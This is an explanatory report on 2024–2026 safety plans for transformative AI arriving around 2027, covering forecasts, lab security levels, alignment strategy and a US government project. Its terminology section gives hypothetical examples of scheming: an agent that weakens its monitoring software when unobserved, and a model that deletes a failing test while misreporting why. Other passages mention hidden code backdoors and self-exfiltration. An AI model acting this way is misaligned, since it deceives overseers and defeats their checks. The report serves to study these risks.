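# AI safety plans written for transformative AI arriving around 2027

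## What it means to plan for transformative AI by 2027

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Over a few years, some forecasters came to expect it much sooner. In 2021, the forecaster Eli Lifland saw an even chance of it by about 2060. By April 2025, his even-odds date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, was 2031. The estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where both work, includes both histories. Researchers call the expectation that transformative AI is only a few years away "short timelines".

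Treaties, legislation, new regulators and basic research usually take longer than a few years, so people who expect transformative AI soon must plan without them. Three well-known texts from 2024 and 2025 address this problem. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) set out a strategy for the United States. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked what an AI company should do at a minimum. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the coming years month by month in a scenario. All three texts centre on AI that can do the work of AI researchers.

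### Why 2027

Some AI companies named dates close to 2027. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote on its website that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines that could work through a task for days or weeks. In the full document it sent to the White House, Anthropic (2025) was more guarded, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company now knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. Time reported that OpenAI has defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman's view that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, might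 come "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days is five and a half years, which points to around 2030.

Company leaders have a commercial reason to sound confident. Hobbhahn acknowledged this but still gave weight to their predicted dates, because insiders see advances before the public does and because people who had left the companies, including Kokotajlo, continued to argue for short timelines.

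Aschenbrenner relied more on trendlines, counting progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). According to the abstract of a talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly 3.2) a year, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together, the two trends multiply "effective" computing power by ten each year, and by ten thousand over four years. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also took four years, and Aschenbrenner likened it to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He argued that a second step of that size, helped by the change from chatbots to agents that act on their own, made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted the concrete version of the claim, that models would by then be able to do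 an AI researcher's job. The multiplication is sound as long as the trends hold, but the argument relies too heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren, since nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from a research scientist.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reached a different date in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by extrapolating a different trend, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. On that trend, systems at the end of 2026 would succeed half the time at benchmark tasks that take a person 16 hours. Greenblatt judged this far short of automating a company's engineering, let alone its research.

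2027 is more than a milestone in these texts because of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes very fast. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the loop in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). More capable systems do research faster, and that research makes them more capable. In the scenario, this loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

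*AI 2027* measures the loop with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise have taken a week and a half. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code ten times faster does not give a multiplier of ten. It also covers only progress in algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power. If progress from computing power continues at its old pace, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter.

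A high multiplier also doesn't last forever. In a hypothetical field where human researchers would have reached hard limits after five to ten years, AI systems with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. Critics of the explosion idea expect progress to slow much earlier. Hobbhahn mentions economist Tamay Besiroglu's argument that scarce hardware could slow the feedback loop, and thinks this is possible but less likely than progress through software alone. Greenblatt is doubtful because AI can make engineers considerably faster well before it makes research as a whole much faster.

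### A most likely year, a median and a possibility

A forecaster who names 2027 may mean several things. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spread the other 50% over the following decades. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is 25%. Forecasts of this kind usually have a median later than their mode, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but at most a few years before it.

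*AI 2027* depicts transformative AI arriving in 2027, which was roughly the year its authors thought most likely (their mode) when it came out. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's was 2028, but it had been 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the story back by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The original version disclosed the difference between the mode and the medians only in a footnote, which many readers missed. The authors moved the disclosure to the foreword in November 2025. Two months later, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with newer medians, which exaggerates any change in the authors' views. The coverage included an Irish Examiner article headlined *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, though the article did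 say that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess.

Hobbhahn gave even odds that an AI able to replace a top researcher at a leading company with no loss of capability would exist by 2027. He asked readers only to grant this timeline more than a 10% chance, which he considered enough reason to have a plan. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and called even that "very concerning".

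A person can think 2027 unlikely and still want a plan for it, much as a city prepares for a flood that it does not expect this decade. This argument holds only if the stakes are high and preparation takes time, and these authors all assume both. A 10% chance is a good reason to have a plan ready, but it does not settle how much a government or foundation should take away from work that would be useful in the other 90% of cases.

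### Forecast, scenario and plan

A forecast assigns probabilities that can be judged against later events. A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. A plan sets out what someone should do, usually on stated assumptions about what others will do.

*AI 2027* is a scenario with supplementary forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. The particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story, for example, had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Picking the most likely event at every step would not have worked either. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, this method would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is slightly more than half.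 The team also insisted that the text "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and hoped that the events in it would not happen.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses trends to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, then proposes a political programme for the United States. Of the three texts, only Hobbhahn's is a plan in the strict sense. He imagines a company that believes it will build AGI by 2027 and has promised to follow his advice, but won't accept more than three months of delay. He called his text a "low-effort post" and hoped that others would write better plans.

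### The terms the plans share

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals and follow the rules that its developers intend. Developers write those rules in a document, for instance that the model must be honest and must refuse to help build weapons, and then train the model on it. *AI 2027* explains that developers cannot look inside the model afterwards to confirm that the training worked. They can only observe that the model seems to be following the rules so far. It might have internalized the rules, or it might follow them only in situations like those it met in training.

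These authors worry most about a third possibility, scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while hiding this from its developers. For example, a coding agent might work flawlessly whenever it expects a review, but weaken the software that monitors it when it expects none. Good behaviour under test is poor evidence against scheming, because a schemer would behave well under test too.

One partial remedy is to monitor the reasoning that many current models write before they act. This chain of thought is legible if people can read it, and faithful if it gives the real reasons for what the model does. Suppose a model has to repair a program that keeps failing a test. If it writes "I cannot find the bug, so I will delete the test", a monitor can catch it. If it deletes the test for that reason but writes that the test was out of date, the text is legible but not faithful. Hobbhahn wanted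 companies to accept higher running costs, up to five times higher in high-stakes uses, to keep this reasoning legible and faithful.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief with the weights would have needed little beyond the computing power to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief could also run it without the safeguards the developer built around its own copy, which is why security comes up in all of these texts.

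RAND's report defines five security levels, each set by the strongest attacker that a developer's protection should withstand. Higher levels include the measures of the levels below them.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept on servers only, not on employees' own devices |
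| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders | A programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a fully isolated network; eight layers |

The upper end of the scale is less settled than the table suggests. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but did not agree at all about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. The levels also do not cover know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a separate scale for research secrets, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation.

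A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the rules might require the company to protect the model's weights against criminal groups before releasing it. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, called a responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. RAND noted in 2024 that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans. Hobbhahn thought they were a step in the right direction but too vague to serve as plans for AGI.

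### What can be finished, and by whom

A two- or three-year deadline limits how much security a company can put in place. Hobbhahn's minimum was SL4 by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. He thought it probably impossible to put everything in SL5 in place within two or three years, so a company would have to choose which parts to do first. RAND had already said that SL5 was "currently not possible" for anyone, that some of the work could take years, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If SL5 is necessary, a plan addressed only to companies cannot succeed.

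Hobbhahn addressed companies anyway, and openly assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in alignment, no major treaty, no large new law in the United States or Britain, and no developer willing to stop racing. Under the first comment on his post, a reader objected that this decided the matter in advance. If a plan assumes that governments will not act in time, it leaves out work that might get them to act, such as briefing senior officials or drafting emergency measures for a government that suddenly becomes alarmed. Hobbhahn's assumption was a reasonable guess in January 2025, but politics can move faster than research when people are frightened.

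A measure that takes four years from January 2025 would come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but in good time if it arrives in 2031, Lifland's median for AGI when *AI 2027* appeared. An author who drops the measure is acting as if transformative AI will arrive in 2027, even if they only called that date possible. Every plan for 2027 therefore has to set out what can be finished in two or three years, and who is able and willing to finish it.

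## June 2024: "Situational Awareness" and the case for a national AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on aligning AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then launched an AGI investment fund and published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* alongside it. The fund gave him a financial interest in the forecast, although he used publicly available numbers that readers can check.

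Aschenbrenner forecast automated AI researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence within a few years after that. He thought superintelligence would determine who won wars, and that the US government would therefore have to take charge of it. He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead of China that it could slow down when safety required it.

### Counting to AGI

The forecast starts from the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner calculated that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. He then counted better algorithms, which have the same effect as more chips because they let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch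 AI found a similar rate for language models, though its estimate was less certain.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 orders |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 3 orders, best guess 2 |
| Both together | 4.5 to 6 orders | 3 to 6 orders, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

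Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, is ten times what the two yearly trends alone would give. He thought that by the end of 2027 a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which would add two orders of magnitude of computing power, was very likely, and that one costing over $100 billion, which would add three, was plausible. Reaching his best guess would therefore require either the larger cluster or unusually fast progress in algorithms.

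"Situational Awareness" uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step or run code. These gains are hard to measure on a single scale, but they can be large. On a set of METR's agent tasks, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time, and later training and better tools raised this to nearly 40%.

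Aschenbrenner expected more such changes to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that could read a company's documents as a new employee does, use a computer as a person does and work on one problem for weeks. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes of human thought, while several months of thought would take millions. Researchers had found that, in the board game Hex, extra thinking time could replace extra training. He calculated that if the same held for language models, learning to think for the equivalent of months would improve a model roughly as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

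Aschenbrenner saw a shortage of text as the most serious obstacle. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He admitted "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but expected labs to get around the problem by having models practise, much as a student works through a textbook's exercises instead of skimming it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had first imitated expert games and then improved by playing against itself. The analogy is reasonable, but most research questions lack the clear win or loss that ends a game of Go. The labs published little about their own attempts, so he had to rely largely on the optimism of people inside them.

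He also argued that if AGI comes soon, it should come this decade. Nobody knows how much effective computing power AGI needs, so he spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. He expected effective computing power to grow by about ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s and much more slowly afterwards, because companies can move from million-dollar to trillion-dollar clusters only once. He therefore thought AGI was most likely to arrive in the late 2020s, though he accepted that reasonable people could put the median later. If the buildup failed to produce AGI within five to ten years, he thought AGI might be a long way off.

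In August 2024 an article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, agreed that the world was unprepared for AGI but pointed out how much depends on when it arrives. Ten years would allow real progress in alignment and in trust between governments, but with only three, states could "justify nearly anything", including nationalising the labs. Aschenbrenner partly conceded the point, writing that regulation might suit a world where AI develops more slowly. His plan is a response to rapid AI development, and a reader who thinks that unlikely has much less reason to accept the plan's drawbacks.

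### From automated researchers to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought this ability would be enough for an intelligence explosion to begin, since the job is done on a computer. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second part of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated how many such researchers the chips of 2027 could run. He assumed tens of millions of chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens from a GPT-4 model, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. The chips could therefore match roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips are kept for experiments.

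This calculation assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of a good researcher's thought, but whether models can reach that level is the question at issue. Aschenbrenner offered the figure only to show what was plausible. He expected about a million times more research effort to make research only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into one year.

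Automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, so research would not speed up by a factor of a million. Aschenbrenner considered the limited supply of chips the most important bottleneck, but he argued that researchers can test many ideas at small scale. The original Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed only eight chips. Automated researchers could also check their code far more thoroughly before running it. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

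Aschenbrenner credited his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument to the idea that automated researchers would speed up progress tenfold. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet they add little to progress at the leading labs, apparently because they lack computing power. If so, a large number of automated researchers might add little too. Aschenbrenner answered that few academics worked on language models and that those who did had no access to the labs' accumulated knowledge. Both points are fair, but they only weaken the comparison with academics, and the tenfold estimate still rests mainly on the opinions of colleagues.

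A second objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years while a leading lab's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold. On this estimate, another hundredfold gain would allow 100 times as many automated researchers, more than the next round of progress would need, so progress would keep accelerating. But the estimate leaves out computing power, which by his own trend also grew about a hundredfold in four years. Some of the improvement in algorithms may have come from the experiments this computing power made possible. During an intelligence explosion, the supply of chips could not grow nearly as fast as the number of researchers.

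Aschenbrenner allowed for some of this friction in a slower version of the forecast. In that version, AI would speed up work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, by more than 3 a year later, and by more than 10 in 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence would still arrive around the end of the decade.

### Locking down the labs

Security comes first in the plan because theft could quickly erase a lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on espionage, Aschenbrenner distinguished model weights from algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas needed to build AGI. Losing the weights becomes most dangerous once a model can automate AI research, because a country far behind could use them to start its own intelligence explosion. The secrets needed protection immediately because labs were already working on ways to overcome the shortage of training text. Aschenbrenner thought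 these secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He predicted that without better security, China would have the key secrets within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest.

His evidence for weak security was mixed. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, yet it rated itself at the lowest of its own five levels. According to an indictment he cited, a Google employee had copied important AI code out of the company by pasting it into a notes application and saving it as PDF files. The Washington Times (2024) reported similar concerns from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had spoken to insiders at leading labs. Its chief executive described lab staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. To protect its sources, Gladstone would not say which labs had which failings, so its findings were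 hard for outsiders to check.

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to begin with measures that some private firms already use. Perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need the full details of a given breakthrough, and the lab could vet them and monitor them closely. Trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Protection against a determined state would require much more:

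- data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, including those that only run finished models
- researchers with security clearances, working in rooms built for classified material
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- regular test attacks by the National Security Agency

A security expert told Leopold Aschenbrenner that even a crash security programme by AI companies would probably not stop China from stealing the model weights if it made this its top priority. The expert said that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. RAND had reached a similar view.

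The labs' usual objection is that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10% slowdown hurts one lab competing with others but does the country little harm if every lab accepts it. He thought progress at 90% speed was better than progress at full speed that China could steal. This is a good argument for a binding rule on all labs, but he instead urged the labs to improve their security at once and expected the government to impose a crackdown later.

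Theft matters more in his account because China could match the United States in hardware. *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, describes Chinese chips as costing two or three times more for the same performance, which a government could afford. The largest clusters would also need about 100 gigawatts of electricity. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has, while American capacity had hardly grown. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to expand its power and chip supplies rapidly. Allies would contribute, but he wanted the clusters in the United States, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

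### Aligning the first systems and using them to align the next

Developers in 2024 aligned models largely by having people rate their answers and rewarding the good ones. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the alignment chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explained why this method fails for systems more capable than their raters. Suppose a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code contains a backdoor for attackers, so training could not punish the model for adding one.

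Aschenbrenner divided the alignment problem in two. People would first align "somewhat-superhuman" systems, which would be good enough to automate research but still built much like current models. Those systems would then do the research needed to align their far more capable successors. Aligning an AI at exactly human level would not be enough, he argued, because he expected that by the time a system matched researchers at their weakest skill, it would be well ahead of them in others, such as mathematics and coding.

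For the first stage he proposed several lines of research. AI assistants could point human reviewers to suspicious parts of a long program. Researchers could study whether a model trained to be honest on questions people can check stays honest on questions they can't. He had worked on this at OpenAI, using a small model to supervise a larger one to imitate people supervising superintelligence. The larger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. He also hoped for lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, and for simple measures to keep a model's chain of thought legible and faithful for as long as possible.

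At the second stage, Aschenbrenner wanted labs to be ready to give a large fraction of their computing power to alignment instead of capabilities. The weak point is that the automated researchers might themselves be misaligned, and he asked whether people could trust what they said about alignment. He also feared that alignment would be harder to automate than capabilities, because progress is harder to measure. The wider debate over relying on AI for this work developed in 2025.

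Aschenbrenner expected some alignment failures, so he added further defences, which he called "superdefense". Labs would keep AI systems on isolated clusters and might use as much computing power to monitor them as to run them. They could leave biology and chemistry out of the training data so a rogue system would know less about making weapons. They would also avoid training models on the outcomes of long tasks for as long as possible, since such training may reward lying or seeking power when they lead to success.

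This last measure conflicts with the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to help turn chatbots into agents that could work independently for weeks. A lab that held back such training might give up some of the progress that was supposed to bring AGI by 2027. He was optimistic about aligning the first systems but much less so about the intelligence explosion that would follow. In a footnote, he called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" that might be the only one available.

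### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner thought companies could not carry out this programme alone, and he did not expect Washington to let them try. *IV. The Project*, the government chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts some form of state AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He described this as a prediction about how frightened governments act. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but a full-scale effort to build one began only in December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner thought the shock might come from a model that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own.

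Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the labs were more likely to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government than to be nationalised. The venture's relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner wanted a national project partly to protect against spies and partly to put superintelligence under the chain of command. Superintelligence could overthrow a government, and he did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control it. He trusted courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders more than the labs' own governance arrangements, which he said had collapsed at their first test. A merged project could also slow down without losing to a domestic rival. He dismissed licensing and safety standards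 as a "category error", because decisions during an intelligence explosion would resemble wartime decisions more than regulatory ones. A reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness* concluded that much existing work on regulating AI companies was missing the point.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a response to the series, accepts that spending and computing power will grow as Aschenbrenner expected, that this will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. It disputes that a government takeover must follow. Aschenbrenner answered that if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, the federal government would obviously step in. That is hard to deny, but the government might still wait until superintelligence exists, and might then only buy the technology and restrict its export.

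The prediction is also easier to defend than the plan because it is broader. A large defence contract would count as "some form" of government project, but it would not by itself merge the labs, keep out Chinese intelligence or give anyone authority to delay a training run. The safety case depends on all three. Aschenbrenner recognised that the project might come too late or be badly run. He wanted it to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to leave time for the security work.

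### A lead to spend, and an agreement afterwards

Aschenbrenner compared the military effect of superintelligence with the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese governments would therefore see falling behind as intolerable.

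A lead would also give the United States time for safety. With a two-year lead, it could delay for six months during the intelligence explosion to test its systems or build defences against new weapons, and still be ahead. With only two months, it would have to choose between proceeding despite the risk and letting China go first. Aschenbrenner opposed an AI pause as a policy, but his own plan depends on being able to pause, with the leading country alone deciding when and for how long.

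*Situational Awareness* rejects one kind of agreement with China and postpones another. Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also see that a few months' advantage could be permanent. In a footnote, he contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. With AI, a country that broke the treaty might win outright, and each side would expect the other to try. He limited this argument to close races and the early period around superintelligence.

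He did want the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal "when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept safety norms and limits on proliferation. The government chapter describes a similar offer to a wider group of countries, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military potential, while the United States would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

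Aschenbrenner assumed that China would have to negotiate once it was losing. In the same chapter, he warned of strong incentives to attack a rival's data centres before the rival's advantage became irreversible, so the time he chose for diplomacy could also be the most dangerous. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon disarm it, and he did not explain what would make that promise credible. His nuclear precedent doesn't explain it either, because the Soviet Union helped negotiate the non-proliferation treaty as a nuclear power and kept its arsenal.

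Other critics objected to the race itself. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner built a dangerous story in which national security outweighs nearly everything else. On this view, telling American officials they must win helps to create the race he predicts. The post also criticises him for being too pessimistic about international cooperation, being too confident that AGI would not lead to nuclear war, and not properly considering a pause.

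Aschenbrenner's implied reply is that both governments will notice the technology anyway, once AI automates software engineering and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. He also acknowledged the danger of war, and saw "a real chance" that AGI would arrive during a world war. But in his security chapter, he calls it fortunate that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, because this gave the labs time to improve their defences. A public campaign for an American victory could shorten that time. The essay may have had little effect on Beijing, but China's leaders would have been much more likely to notice a large government project.

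The plan keeps company security, monitoring and AI-assisted alignment research, and relies on the US government to enforce them. It drops ordinary regulation and postpones agreement with China until the United States can largely set the terms. It does not settle who would run the project or how Congress and the courts would restrain it, beyond suggesting that the Senate confirm the key officials. It also has no alternative if the government fails to act in time. The labs would then still be competing, and none could count on its rivals to slow down when it did.

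## Late 2024 to January 2025: plans for what an AI company could do alone

Aschenbrenner's plan depended on the US government taking charge before the intelligence explosion began. Other researchers wrote plans for AI companies to follow if the government did not take charge in time. These plans built on a strategy that many safety researchers had followed in 2024 but had not written up as a plan.

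### The unwritten plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, reconstructs that strategy. AI companies would gain time by promising to slow down if their models became dangerous. Meanwhile, researchers would develop AI systems that could do useful research, along with ways to keep those systems from causing harm. People would then turn the systems' work into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

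The promises were conditional, like those in the companies' safety frameworks. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them as red lines. For instance, a company might promise that if one of its models learned to copy itself to outside computers, the company would stop training more capable models until its security could prevent this. Such a promise requires little of the company until the danger appears, so it is easier to obtain than an agreement to stop immediately.

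A distant second choice was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and use that lead to work on safety. According to a later part of *Have we already lost?*, this looked unpromising in 2024 because most observers thought Anthropic's models were behind OpenAI's.

The strategy assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, and that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI help. The methods for keeping the research systems safe could therefore be improvised. They had to work for AI that made researchers two or three times as productive, but not for superintelligence. This made the technical problem much easier but the last step harder, because someone would have to describe the remaining problems precisely enough for AI systems to work on them, even if those systems were good only at tasks with easily checked results.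 This step got the least attention, and many people hoped to "wing it".

In practice, under this strategy, people and money went to Anthropic, to tests for dangerous capabilities, and to safety methods that worked on current models. Support also went to research into how models work internally, which AI systems might later continue.

The person who reconstructed the strategy had helped write the blog post that proposed responsible scaling policies, and by 2026 thought that companies' unilateral promises were unlikely to hold. They may remember the strategy as tidier than it was. One commenter objected that this had been the plan of the community around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and not of the whole field. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had put much of its work into keeping other plans possible.

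### Bowman's checklist

A version of this strategy came in September 2024 from Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic. Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic or a similar developer would have to accomplish for superhuman AI to go well. It did not commit Anthropic to anything, and Bowman expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He defined transformative AI as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely. He thought such AI, if possible, would probably arrive within the decade, in a political and business world much like that of 2024.

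The checklist has three phases, based on what the company's best models can do. During preparation, the phase before transformative AI, the company's top priority is perhaps to stay close to the frontier, within the limits of its safety rules. Bowman argued that a company without frontier models could not do the most relevant safety research. The company would also have to largely solve alignment for the first transformative systems. Some risk of misalignment would be tolerable, because nobody would yet trust AI with the most important decisions and other safeguards would limit the damage. Bowman did not want to settle for aligning one research assistant used only by experts inside the company, because the company would need to sell its systems widely to survive.

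Bowman proposed a test for safety frameworks, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears about AGI. In the test, a rival company adopts the framework as binding policy and puts someone who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense in charge of it. The framework passes if the rival would still behave safely, or if its failures would at least be obvious. Bowman doubted that Anthropic's framework could pass unless the company let trusted outside organisations judge its safety evidence. Because a company cannot create its own independent judge, he called the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not address directly.

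In the next phase, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI greatly speeds up research on both capabilities and safety. The company has to protect its model weights against attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority. By the end of the phase, it must also have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or the almost equally hard problem of building an AI that reliably accepts correction. Automated researchers would do much of this work, while people would keep enough understanding to judge the results. The phase might end abruptly if an intelligence explosion began.

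The final phase, life with broadly superhuman AI, has no tasks. Bowman thought a company that still had major safety problems by then probably could not recover from a serious mistake. He hoped that democratically legitimate institutions would be making the main decisions.

*The Checklist* is much more detailed about preparation than about the period when the company has to solve its hardest problem. A commenter proposed a different goal for that period: build AI systems that people could trust as much as well-regarded humans, and hand the work over to them. The commenter wanted more than three years between this handover and the point when competition would force a company to build far more capable systems. Hobbhahn's plan, published four months after *The Checklist*, allows a delay of three months.

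### Hobbhahn's test case

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* appeared at the start of January 2025. He found Bowman's checklist and a similar 2022 list by Holden Karnofsky insufficient for the stakes, though he accepted that neither was meant to be a full plan. He thought models were becoming capable enough that it was irresponsible to continue without a full plan.

His test case is a company that expects AGI by 2027. Because of the three-month limit on delay, the company cannot wait for a new theory of alignment, but it can still take measures that run alongside its other work if it will pay for the staff and computing power.

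Hobbhahn gave this company roughly the following future:

| Year | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes; tasks of two to four hours if people work hard to get the best from the model |
| 2025 | Tasks of two to four hours reliably; sometimes research good enough for a conference workshop |
| 2026 | Eight-hour tasks reliably; sometimes original research good enough for a top conference |
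| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company |
| 2028 | Supply a company with 10,000 to a million automated researchers; do almost any knowledge-based job |
| 2029 | Do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, including physical ones |
| 2030 | Work throughout society, including politics and the military, as billions of superhuman systems |

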